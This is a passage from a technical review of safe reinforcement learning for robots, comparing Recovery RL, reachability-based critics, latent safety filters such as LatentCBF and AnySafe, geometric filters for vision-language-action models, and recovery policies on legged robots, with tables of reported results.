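Four of the five rivals had the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, so better data about accidents can't explain its advantage over those four. Few papers in this field hold so much fixed, but the comparison is still not perfectly even. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the critic's discount and the risk threshold for Recovery RL first, then reused those settings for the rivals, whose penalty weights they tuned separately. The version of SQRL in the table adds a filter to the Lagrangian method but omits the original's gentler pretraining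 task. Recovery RL also started online training with a policy already trained to retreat, while the rivals had only a critic's score to learn from.

They measured success by a ratio that they updated after every attempt:

(tasks completed so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1)

By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation. The other methods often completed about as many tasks, but with many more violations. On the task with the moving arm, however, Recovery RL succeeded fewer times than the most successful of the other methods.

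The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are delicate and hard to control precisely. The robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red plastic obstacles, using an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was 3 times that of the next best method. However, the only methods it faced on the robot were Lagrangian relaxation and unconstrained training, with three runs each. (The project page by Thananjeyan and colleagues claims larger gains, 2 to 80 times in simulation and 12 times on the robot. Its summary describes a different physical task, so the figures may come from an earlier version of the experiments.)

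Thananjeyan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time in the block-lifting task. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining hurt much less than skipping the pretraining, so most of the benefit came from the staged accidents. A few accidents may be enough, since 1,000 steps gave good results and would contain only about 18 violations at the recorded rate. This is encouraging for anyone who has to stage accidents on real hardware, but it comes from one simulated task with a handful of blocks.

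The competing methods were also harder to tune. The best starting weight for Lagrangian relaxation ranged from 10 to 5,000 depending on the task. A risk threshold, by contrast, lies between 0 and 1 and has a rough meaning, and Recovery RL kept violations fairly low over a range of thresholds on the block-lifting task.

### What the ratio hides

A single score makes methods easy to rank, but very different robots can get the same score. A robot with 99 completed tasks and no violations scores 100, and so does one with 999 completed tasks and nine violations. The second robot is more useful if a violation means a nudged block, but unacceptable if it means a broken surgical arm.

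The ratio is also unstable when violations are rare. A robot with 400 successes and no violations scores 401, and a single violation cuts that to 200.5. Recovery RL almost never violated constraints in the two simplest navigation tasks, so a large multiple there may depend on only a few violations. A robot that never moves scores 1, which is higher than the score of a robot with 500 successes and 600 violations.

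The accident count starts only when online training does, so it omits the staged accidents, including those on the real robot, where 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation. Leaving them out favours Recovery RL over the reward penalty, which used no such records, but doesn't affect the comparison with rivals that used the same ones. It also understates the total number of accidents, which is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to train a robot this way.

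The supplement reports successes and violations separately, and these counts mostly support the ranking. Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every simulated task, and any method with fewer violations also completed the task less often. However, the "20 times" figure does not mean 20 times fewer accidents.

### Accidents during recovery

Thananjeyan and colleagues checked which policy was in control during each violation. The table shows the share of violations that occurred with the recovery policy already active. It omits the two simplest navigation tasks, which had almost no violations.

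| Task | Recovery by descending the critic | Recovery by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not run |

In most tasks, the critic flagged the danger before the accident, but the recovery policy failed to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues see this as good news, because a robot that can detect danger could call a person instead of relying on the recovery policy. That would help only if the danger were flagged early enough, and the table doesn't show whether it was because, as they note, they count both late warnings and mistakes by the recovery policy as recovery failures.

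On the surgical robot, the only real hardware in the study, the recovery policy was never active when a violation occurred. The critic had scored those actions as safe, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. With the moving arm, most of the planner's violations also occurred while the task policy was in control. The results from the simulated mazes are therefore not enough to conclude that critics are the easy part of the problem.

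In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) address this failure by adding a second trigger. Their recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is high, and also when the critic has too little evidence to support its prediction. They train the policy entirely offline, from recordings in which a person steers the robot out of near-failures, because practising recovery on real hardware would bring the robot close to an accident. The policy is trained to keep the critic's score low while staying close to what the person did. They tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm that plugs in a USB connector, and report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based safe reinforcement learning. These gains are smaller than the multiples reported in 2020, but they are based on direct counts of unsafe events.

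SEVI also stores the executed transitions for the task policy, without relabelling them. The task policy still learned to insert the connector, which seems to contradict the ablation from 2020. One possible reason is that SEVI's learner trains on task demonstrations throughout. In the block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used demonstrations only to prepare the task policy's reward critic.

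### When the two policies work against each other

Switching back and forth between the task and recovery policies makes a robot jerk at the edge of the safe region and can also keep it from reaching its goal. If the goal is directly behind an obstacle, the task policy drives the robot forward, the recovery policy drives it back, and the robot makes no progress.

Thananjeyan and colleagues saw their maze robot bounce back and forth like this early in training. Relabelling eventually fixed the problem because the task policy learned that driving at the wall gets it nowhere, and late in training the recovery policy rarely had to act. However, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that their robots sometimes stayed stuck at the edge of the zone even after both policies had finished training. They also point out that the two policies can help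 each other. For example, if the obstacle is behind the robot and the goal is in front, moving away from the obstacle also brings the robot closer to the goal.

Their method has three stages. A random policy explores and the critic learns from its collisions. A recovery policy then trains with the negative of the critic's score as its reward. Finally the task policy trains with the same switching rule as in Recovery RL. To reduce the conflict, they add an auxiliary reward to the task reward:

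b(s, a) = α f(Q_risk(s, a)) ⟨a, a_rec⟩

Here *a* is the task policy's action and a_rec is the recovery policy's. The function f rises from near 0 to 1 as the risk increases, so the extra term matters only when the risk is high. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is positive when the two actions point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The weight α sets the size of the effect.

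Suppose α = 1 and the robot is at the edge of the zone, where f is close to 1. The recovery action is one unit backwards. The task policy loses about 1 in reward if it proposes moving one unit forwards, loses nothing if it proposes moving sideways, and gains about 1 if it proposes moving one unit backwards. Turning aside now earns more reward than pushing ahead, which encourages the robot to go around the obstacle.

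Wang and colleagues prove that with a very large α, the best single action in a risky state is the recovery action. The proof assumes a similarity measure that peaks when the two actions are equal. The dot product doesn't peak there, because a longer action in the same direction scores higher. The positive half of the term might also let a robot collect the bonus repeatedly by drifting in and out of danger.

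They tested the method in one simulated navigation task, with two versions of f. While the recovery policy was on, the extra reward made little difference. The average ratio of reward to cost during training was 2.56 without the extra reward and 2.67 with either version. The effect appeared when they ran the trained task policies without the recovery policy.

| Training method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
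| Unconstrained | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Recovery policy | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Recovery policy and auxiliary reward, first version | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Recovery policy and auxiliary reward, second version | 22.6 | 5.8 |

Training the task policy alongside a recovery policy halved its cost, even though its reward contained no penalty. Relabelling-style training can therefore teach some caution, at least in this task, where dangerous routes were also slow. The auxiliary reward reduced the cost further, but it puts a safety term back into the task policy's objective, which Recovery RL was designed to avoid. Wang and colleagues also tried the auxiliary reward without a recovery policy. This improved on unconstrained training, but they concluded that the robot still needed the recovery policy's takeovers to stay safe while learning.

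One of their side results conflicts with the advice to match the critic to the robot's actual behaviour. A critic that evaluated the random policy worked better than one that evaluated the recovery policy. Only the first critic's scores fell off evenly with distance from an obstacle. A random policy hits obstacles from every side, so a critic may learn more about where they are from it than from a careful policy.

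### Accept, correct or recover

A frozen task policy can't learn to avoid conflict with the recovery policy. In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) ran Recovery RL around frozen policies as a baseline for their own method. In a medium-sized simulated maze, it reduced the share of attempts with a collision from 59% to 41%. In a larger maze, the share rose from 65% to 69%, and the average number of collisions per attempt rose from 18 to 28. A robot that moves back and forth at the edge of the risky zone has many chances to touch the wall.

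Their own method adds a milder response between doing nothing and taking over. It uses a critic with two outputs, one for the risk of a collision and one for a softer cost that grows as the robot approaches an obstacle. Each proposed action goes through these checks:

- **Accept.** If the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle, or the predicted risk is low, it executes the action unchanged.
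- **Correct.** If the risk is moderate, or two copies of the critic disagree, the method samples nearby actions and refines the best of them. It uses the result only if the predicted collision risk drops by a set margin.
- **Recover.** If the risk is high and the obstacle is very close, a recovery policy takes over. It adds an adjustment to the proposed action instead of replacing it outright, so some of the task policy's intention survives.

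In the clearest comparison, a simulated arm had to carry an object over a wall from the same 150 starting positions under both the unfiltered policy and the three-response method.

| Method | Tasks completed | Attempts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 90% | 94% |
| Recovery RL, threshold 0.5 | 0% | 6% |
| Recovery RL, threshold 0.8 | 92% | 97% |
| Accept, correct or recover | 95% | 13% |

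At the lower threshold, Recovery RL kept the arm away from the wall but never completed the task. At the higher threshold, it completed the task but prevented almost nothing. This test is hard for Recovery RL because freezing the task policy removes the relabelled training that made the method work in 2020. Chen and Nan also trained each method only once on this task, and chose the threshold of 0.8 afterwards by trying several on the same trained model.

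Their tests of the separate responses are better evidence for the middle step. In the medium maze, the collision rate fell from 62% to 46% with correction alone, 42% with recovery alone, and 31% with both. In the large maze, it was 46% with correction alone, 51% with recovery alone, and 40% with both. For the arm at the wall, adding correction to recovery raised collision-free attempts from 108 to 130 out of 150, with no change in task success. It also reduced takeovers from 12.6 to 10.8 per attempt, because small early changes kept the arm out of some situations that would have required a takeover. All of these tests ran in simulators that supplied the exact distance to the nearest obstacle, which a robot in a kitchen would have to estimate from its sensors.

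## What if the critic asks whether safety is still possible?

In the example with states A, B and C, the risk critic scored even a retreat as dangerous, because the policy went back to pushing afterwards. Control engineers have long computed a different quantity, which measures how safe the robot can stay if it acts as safely as possible from now on. By this measure, a robot close to failure counts as safe as long as it can still avoid it. They call the method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, after the differential equation that this quantity satisfies in continuous time.

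### The best worst margin

The analysis starts from a safety margin l(s), which is positive while the robot is in an acceptable state and negative once it is in violation. For a mobile robot, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The margin describes only the current state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a simulated car that always drives at 1 metre per second and can turn by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 metres. If the car heads straight for the middle of a round obstacle half a metre in radius, it has to start turning about half a metre before the edge. At 30 centimetres from the edge, the margin is still positive, but no steering can prevent the collision.

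The reachability value V(s) accounts for this. Take every possible way of acting from state *s*, find the smallest margin that the robot would meet along each, and keep the largest of these minimums:

V(s) = max over ways of acting [ min over time l(sₜ) ]

If V(s) is positive, the robot has at least one way to avoid a violation forever. All such states together form the safe set. If V(s) is negative, a violation is unavoidable, as it is for the car at 30 centimetres. The value also obeys a recursion, because the worst margin from now on is either the current one or the worst one still to come:

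V(s) = min( l(s), max V(s′) )

Here the max runs over the actions the robot can take now, and s′ is the state that follows.

For small problems, a computer can solve this equation on a grid of states, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five variables. An arm with seven joints has 14, a position and a speed for each joint.

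### A version that a network can learn

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, made the recursion suitable for reinforcement learning by adding a discount:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min( l(s), max Q(s′, a′) )

The max now runs over the next action a′. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the attempt continues for another step. If the attempt ends, only the current margin counts. The discount also makes training settle on a single answer, because each full update shrinks the gap between any two estimates to at most γ times its size. Without the discount, a wrong initial guess can persist, as it can in the risk recursion when γ_risk is 1.

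Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two fields differently, by recovering a reachable set from a cost that accumulates over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

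To see how the scores differ from predicted risk, give A a margin of 1, B a margin of 0.2 and C a margin of −1. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that a push at B now always leads to C. C scores −1, so

Q(B, push) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × min(0.2, −1) = −0.88

A push at A leads to B, where the better action is to retreat. If the retreat scores 0.2, then

Q(A, push) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min(1, 0.2) = 0.28

Q(B, retreat) = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × min(0.2, 0.28) = 0.2

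The last line confirms the assumed 0.2. The table compares these scores with the risk recursion for a policy that always pushes, using γ_risk = 0.8.

| State and action | Reachability score (safe above 0) | Predicted risk if the policy always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A, push | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| B, push | −0.88 | 0.80 |
| B, retreat | 0.20 | 0.51 |

A reachability filter lets the robot enter B because it can still leave, and blocks only the push at B. At a threshold of 0.3, the risk critic again forbids all three actions, and would keep forbidding them until the robot learned to retreat and the critic's estimates reflected that. The reachability critic can learn that entering B is safe even from a reckless policy's data, because its target uses the best next action instead of the one the policy would take.

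This permission depends on the recovery policy retreating at B. If the learned policy performs worse than the critic estimates, the score can be positive even when the robot can't escape.

A reachability score isn't a probability either, which matters when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a push at B leads to C one time in ten and otherwise back to A. If the recursion uses the average next value, which is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.28 = 0.15, the push scores 0.16 and passes, even though it causes a violation 10% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues use this average, but note that a more cautious designer could use the worst of several sampled outcomes.

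As with predicted risk, the discount limits how far ahead the critic warns. Suppose a robot has a margin of 1 now but cannot avoid reaching a state with a margin of −1. At γ = 0.9, its score is −0.06 six steps before the violation and 0.04 seven steps before, so at seven steps it counts as safe even though the violation is already unavoidable. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the warning to 68 steps. Hsu and colleagues point out that this discounted recursion, which considers only safety, is not guaranteed to err on the side of caution.

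Their own recursion adds a goal, since a robot can often stay safe by standing still. A state passes only if the robot can reach a target without a violation on the way. Checking the two requirements separately isn't enough, because in some states a robot can either reach its target or stay safe, but not both. When the discounted version of this recursion is solved exactly, the robot can succeed from every state that passes, and nearly all states from which it can succeed pass as γ approaches 1.

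### Learning the margin from camera images

These methods need a formula for the margin and a way to predict the next state. Both are available for a car and a round obstacle, but nobody has a formula for how close an open bag of sweets is to spilling. Nakamura and colleagues learn the margin and the prediction from recordings and call the result a Latent Safety Filter.

A world model makes the predictions. Its encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A failure classifier provides the margin. People mark the images that show a violation, such as sweets spilled on the table, but they don't have to work out which earlier movement caused the spill. Training then pushes the classifier's output above a small positive value for safe images and below the matching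 negative value for the marked ones.

The critic and a recovery policy then train inside the world model, or "in imagination". Each imagined attempt starts from a recorded image. The recovery policy chooses actions, the world model predicts what follows, the classifier supplies the margins, and the critic learns from the discounted recursion. In the car task, these attempts lasted only 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recordings. This stage requires no further accidents by the robot and no demonstrations of recovery.

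At run time, the filter uses the world model to predict the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If the critic's value for that state is above a threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, it executes the recovery policy's action. In theory the threshold should be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 or 0.4 in the manipulation tasks to allow for errors and delays.

The car problem has an exact solution to compare with. The image-based critic correctly classified 97.6% of states as safe or unsafe, and a critic given the car's true position correctly classified 98.0%. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, the image-based recovery policy kept the car safe in 240, against 246 for the policy given the true position. So on this simple problem, working from images reduced performance only slightly.

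The next test resembles the block lifting in *Recovery RL*. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them, though it could touch, push and tilt them. In one rollout where both red blocks toppled, the classifier detected the failure only at the final step, 28. The critic's value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

The task policy's reward already penalized toppled blocks, and Nakamura and colleagues had tuned the weights. They compared the policy with and without a filter over 50 rollouts. They also trained a SQRL-style risk critic as an alternative filter, using the same world model and failure classifier.

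| Method | Safe success | Violation | Incomplete but safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent Safety Filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The rival critic evaluated a policy that always took the least risky action, so it avoided the pessimism of a critic trained on reckless behaviour. The comparison is therefore mainly about the score itself and the recovery policy each critic produces. The Latent Safety Filter had violations in 10 rollouts and the risk critic at 0.1 had them in 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The jump from 4% to 70% incomplete is much clearer and shows how hard the risk threshold was to set. However, Nakamura and colleagues report only one threshold for their filter on this task, so the table can't show whether the filter's threshold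 is easier to choose.

### The bag of Skittles

For the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of these the robot moved at random, in 150 a person lifted the bag safely, and in 150 a person spilled it.

To get a task policy that would spill reliably, Nakamura and colleagues then taught one to lift the bag by its closed end, using 100 demonstrations in which they had secretly sealed the opening. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 rollouts, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one Skittle in 15 rollouts both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with a policy that already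 spilled very little.

The same filter also worked with a human operator. It stopped the operator from yanking the closed end upwards, slowed sideways movements, and did not interfere with a lift by the open end.

Nakamura and colleagues also replayed a recorded spill with bags that were not in the world model's training data. The filter prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed for two of the three varieties of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. For one of these two, it started to intervene before the spill, but too late or in the wrong way. They suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to those in training, but the transition model had not been trained on how a stiffer bag moves.

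### Why switching stalls the task

The Skittles filter switches to a recovery policy that ignores the task, so the two policies can work against each other, as they did in Recovery RL. If the task policy keeps proposing the same unsafe lift, the robot stalls. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces LatentCBF, which corrects the task policy's actions instead of switching to another policy.

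A control barrier function B is positive in safe states, and in each of them the robot has at least one action that satisfies

B(s′) ≥ α B(s)

where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.9 and B at 0.5, the next value has to be at least 0.45. The robot may approach the edge of the safe region, but it loses at most a tenth of its remaining safety per step and so never crosses. The filter picks the action closest to the task policy's proposal that meets this condition. An undiscounted reachability value can serve as B, so in principle one could put the Skittles critic straight into the formula.

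This works badly in practice for two reasons. The failure classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, so its output is nearly the same for all safe images and drops abruptly at a failure. A critic built on it gives nearly every action the same high score until an accident is close, so the filter can't use the scores to choose between actions. The critic also trains on the recovery policy's behaviour, which may never include grasping the bag, so at run time it may have to score grasps and lifts it never learned about.

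To smooth the margin, LatentCBF mixes a safe latent state with a failed one in random proportions and trains the classifier so that its output changes at a set rate along the line between them. This needs no extra labels. To cover the missing actions, LatentCBF uses the task policy for half of the critic's imagined attempts and the recovery policy for the other half.

At run time, the filter samples thousands of candidate actions from both policies, discards those that break the condition and picks the one closest to the proposed action. If none passes, it uses the recovery policy. Scoring 7,600 candidates takes about 10 milliseconds because the critic rates each action directly. Running the world model for every candidate used up the graphics card's memory at 50 candidates.

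Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues support the smoothing with a theorem that the steepest slope of the value is at most the steepest slope of the margin, times a factor that depends on γ and on how fast nearby states drift apart. They conclude that a smooth value requires a smooth margin, but an upper bound shows only that a smooth margin is enough. The theorem also assumes that the distance between nearby states grows at each step by a factor that, multiplied by γ, stays below 1, and a toppling block or a spilling bag could easily break that condition.

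The experiments are better evidence. In a simulated car task, the smoother margin and the correction together changed the task policy's steering by 1.1 on average when the filter intervened, compared with 2.0 for a switching filter that used the same critic. This is the 45% reduction the paper reports. A switching filter that used the older, unsmoothed critic changed the steering by 1.5, so the reduction from the earlier method is about 27%.

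The real-arm experiment with the bag of Skittles had 20 trials from each of three starting positions. The table gives the average over all three positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Correction without the smoother margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Switching prevented every spill, but the robot stalled instead each time, so it completed the task no more often than with no filter. LatentCBF doubled the completion rate. Correction without the smoother margin didn't raise it, so the margin was necessary. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, leaving out the task policy's data led to erratic movements and spills in 20% of trials.

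The average depends heavily on the starting positions. Where the task policy always grasped the bag unsafely, LatentCBF raised the rate of safe lifts from 10% under switching to 100%. The rate reached only 40% where the grasp varied from trial to trial, partly because the corrections moved the arm into positions that the frozen task policy hadn't learned to continue from.

### Constraints chosen at run time

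A Latent Safety Filter has one definition of failure built into its classifier. To make the robot keep crumbs off a different part of the table, someone has to label new failures and train a new critic. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a picture of the unwanted outcome instead.

Agrawal and colleagues defined the margin as the negative of a similarity score between the current image and the user's picture. Raw similarity between latent states worked poorly because two images can look alike for reasons unrelated to safety, so they trained a small projector network to make similarity reflect the positions of the objects. During training in imagination, they drew random images from the recordings and treated each as the forbidden outcome. The critic and recovery policy also take that image as input, so one pair of networks covers many constraints.

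The user also has to decide how similar two images must be to count as the same failure. Agrawal and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to choose an alarm threshold that keeps the error rate within a chosen bound. People label pairs of images that count as the same failure, and the method sets the threshold to catch, say, 90% of such pairs. The guarantee covers recognising a failure that is already visible, but not the critic's forecasts, whose errors Agrawal and colleagues assume to be small.

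The simulated car experiment used 50 different constraint images. The average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states was 94.2% for the adjustable filter and 96.5% for a filter trained for one fixed obstacle. Making the filter adjustable therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, at least when the constraint is a simple position. Without the projector, the adjustable filter's average fell to 75.5%.

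An operator used a real robot arm to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush. Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeps that headed for a forbidden region, and the chocolates came too close to it less than 2% of the time. When they chose a region halfway between two that fixed filters had trained on, AnySafe recognised the danger, but all three fixed filters missed it. The method handles only images like those in the world model's training data. Its projector also needed labelled object positions, which are much harder to supply for a spill than for a chocolate.

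### Filters built from geometry

A filter that only has to prevent collisions can work without a learned critic. *VLSA* describes AEGIS, a filter that uses geometry to correct the actions of a frozen VLA. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, reads the instruction and identifies the object most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that object in the picture, depth cameras supply its shape, and the filter encloses it in the smallest ellipsoid that fits. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper.

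The gap *h* between the two ellipsoids is the control barrier function. The filter changes the VLA's proposed action as little as possible while keeping the gap from shrinking faster than 10*h* per second. The gripper may therefore approach at up to 1 metre per second when the gap is 10 centimetres, but at only 10 centimetres per second when the gap is 1 centimetre. The filter's calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

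*VLSA* tests the filter with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, in 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles. With full control over position and rotation, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. In these scenes, knocking something over often ruins the task, so avoiding collisions also helps the robot complete it. Success fell only in the group of long tasks, from 54.3% to 46.3%.

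The paper proves that the gripper will never touch the obstacle if the filter has identified and measured it correctly. Collisions still occurred in nearly a third of the episodes. The paper attributes them to perception errors and to the rest of the arm, which the filter does not cover. It also reports that, as with LatentCBF, a detour can take the VLA to heights that were rare in its training data, where it may behave erratically.

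AEGIS picks its obstacle from the scene before the robot moves. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Model Already Knows* that this process is too slow to repeat during a task, so the filter can't follow moving objects. They get the same information from the VLA itself. A VLA contains many attention heads, components that weight some parts of the image more than others, and they found one in π0.5 that reliably gives more weight to the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter lets the robot approach that object and treats everything else as an obstacle, updating the positions at every step. If the head doesn't clearly single out one object, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

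The baseline imitates AEGIS, using an obstacle position taken from the simulator at the start and never updated. The table shows the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision, averaged over four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once | 59% | 26% |
| Attention-guided | 57% | 56% |

With fixed obstacles, reading the target from the VLA worked almost as well as knowing the obstacle perfectly. With moving obstacles, the one-time estimate was hardly better than no filter. The attention-guided filter needs about 49 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 that a rate of 20 actions a second allows. Park and colleagues call their distance formula a practical margin because it includes a simplification that gives up the formal guarantee.

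### What geometry leaves out

An ellipsoid can mark where the gripper must not go, but many household constraints are about what happens to objects. In the block-lifting task, the arm has to squeeze between the red blocks and may push them a little. Ellipsoids around the blocks would forbid the contact that the task needs, but without them the arm would be free to topple the blocks. With the bag of Skittles, the distance between gripper and bag is zero whichever end the gripper holds, but the same upward movement is safe when it holds the open end and causes a spill when it holds the closed end.

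Geometric filters also assume that stopping is safe. AEGIS models the gripper as moving exactly as commanded, so it can halt at any moment, and every position outside the obstacle counts as safe. That is reasonable for a slow arm near a vase. But once a block has tipped past its balance point or the sweets have started to slide, stopping the arm no longer helps, so the filter needs a value that accounts for what happens next.

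However, a geometric filter can protect an object that was not in any training data, as long as the cameras detect it. It needs no recorded accidents, and an engineer can inspect the ellipsoid to see why the filter blocked a movement. A latent filter needed 150 recorded spills of one kind of sweet and still failed on another brand. A kitchen robot would face both kinds of hazard, but none of these studies tests a geometric filter and a latent one on the same task.

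## Have recovery policies worked on walking robots?

Walking is a harder physical test for recovery policies than the surgical arm in *Recovery RL*. A walking robot has only a fraction of a second to correct a bad step, and if it freezes in mid-stride it may fall over, which can break it. A robot arm that stops halfway through a movement usually stays where it is.

### Learning to walk without falling

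*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a project at Google in which a four-legged robot, the 12.7 kg Unitree A1, learned new gaits on the real machine. The learner policy chooses gait settings, such as how often the legs step and where the feet land. A conventional controller then calculates the motor torques, using a simple physics model that treats the robot as a single body pushed by its feet.

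Yang and colleagues used limits set by hand, not a safety critic, to decide when the recovery policy takes over. On the A1, it took over when the body was below 20 or above 30 centimetres, tilted more than 15 degrees, moved sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second, or rolled faster than 0.5 radians per second. They based the first version of these limits on a theory of where a robot must step to stop itself, then adjusted them on the real robot while a random policy moved its legs. The limits describe the robot's current state, but they are tight enough to give early warning, since the robot counts as fallen only when its body drops below 10 centimetres.

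In *Recovery RL*, the recovery policy returns control as soon as the task policy proposes one action that passes the safety check. Yang and colleagues instead use the physics model to simulate how the robot would move under the learner policy, and return control only if the robot would stay within the safety limits for a set time. They tested several look-ahead times in a simulated catwalk task, in which the robot learns to walk with its left and right feet close together.

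| Switching rule | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set limits, no look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Hand-set limits, 0.16 seconds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Hand-set limits, 0.32 seconds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Without the look-ahead, the robot fell almost as often as it did under Recovery RL, but the recovery policy took over less than a quarter as often and the robot earned more reward. The hand-set limits therefore mainly reduced interruptions, and the look-ahead prevented falls. Yang and colleagues attribute Recovery RL's frequent interventions to its critic, which overestimated the learner's risk because it had trained on a policy that tries to cause violations.

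The look-ahead needed too much computation for the real A1, so it was switched off there and each recovery lasted one second. A conventional controller tuned in simulation also replaced the learned recovery policy, because it worked better on the hardware. Three of the four simulated tasks were carried over to the real robot.

| Task | Training time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
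| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 41% closer together than normal |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | Up to four jumps without losing balance |

(The paper says "less than 5 falls" for the last task. The figure of four comes from Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a blog post about the same experiments.)

Yang and colleagues relabel the learner's records as *Recovery RL* does, and also subtract a point of reward each time the recovery policy acts, which teaches the learner to avoid being interrupted. In the efficient-gait task, the recovery policy's share of the steps fell from 20% to almost zero. In the two-leg task, it fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, even though that policy had already trained in simulation. The recovery policy controlled the robot for most of those 28 minutes, so the four falls are better evidence about that policy than about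 the learner.

The hardware results don't include a full comparison with other methods because, according to Yang and colleagues, the robot fell with most of them before it could collect the ten attempts needed for one update. With Recovery RL, the robot didn't fall during the first batch of catwalk attempts, but the recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the hand-set limits, and a robot learns its task very slowly when the recovery policy takes over that often.

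### Running past obstacles

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses collisions instead of falls. Its robot, a Unitree Go1, runs past obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second, while most earlier systems stayed below 1 metre per second for safety. A fast policy learns in simulation to reach a goal within a few seconds. It earns reward for speed and loses 100 points for a collision, so it already learns to avoid obstacles to some extent. A second policy handles the cases where that isn't enough.

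A reach-avoid value decides when to switch. It estimates whether the fast policy, if left in control, would reach the goal without a collision. The recursion is a variant of the reachability backup, but with the sign reversed, so that negative values are safe:

V(s) = max( ζ(s), min( l(s), V(s′) ) )

Here ζ is positive during a collision, *l* is zero or negative at the goal, and s′ is the state that the fast policy leads to next. Suppose the robot reaches the goal, where *l* is −0.5. One step earlier, *l* is 0.3, but the min is −0.5 because of the next state's value, and the same value carries back to the start. If the robot hits something on the way, the value there is 1, and the values of the states leading up to it become positive.

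An ordinary reachability critic has to find the best next action at every update. This value is computed only for the fast policy, so He and colleagues could train that policy first, record 200,000 simulated episodes of it, and fit the value to the recordings. But, as with a risk critic, the value may mark a state as dangerous even if a more careful policy would get through it safely. It also needs retraining if the fast policy changes.

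The value network takes as input the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles in 11 directions ahead, so the robot can check a different velocity by substituting it for the current one. Another network estimates the distances from depth camera images. When the value rises to −0.05 or above, the robot searches for the forward, sideways and turning speeds that would bring it closest to the goal in the next 0.05 seconds while keeping the value below −0.05. The search takes at most five steps of gradient descent.

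The recovery policy then tries to match that velocity as quickly as possible, without any information about the obstacles. Its training includes starts at up to 5.5 metres per second, and the robot may touch its knees to the ground to brake. Because the search also accounts for the goal, recovery interferes less with the task than a policy that only retreats.

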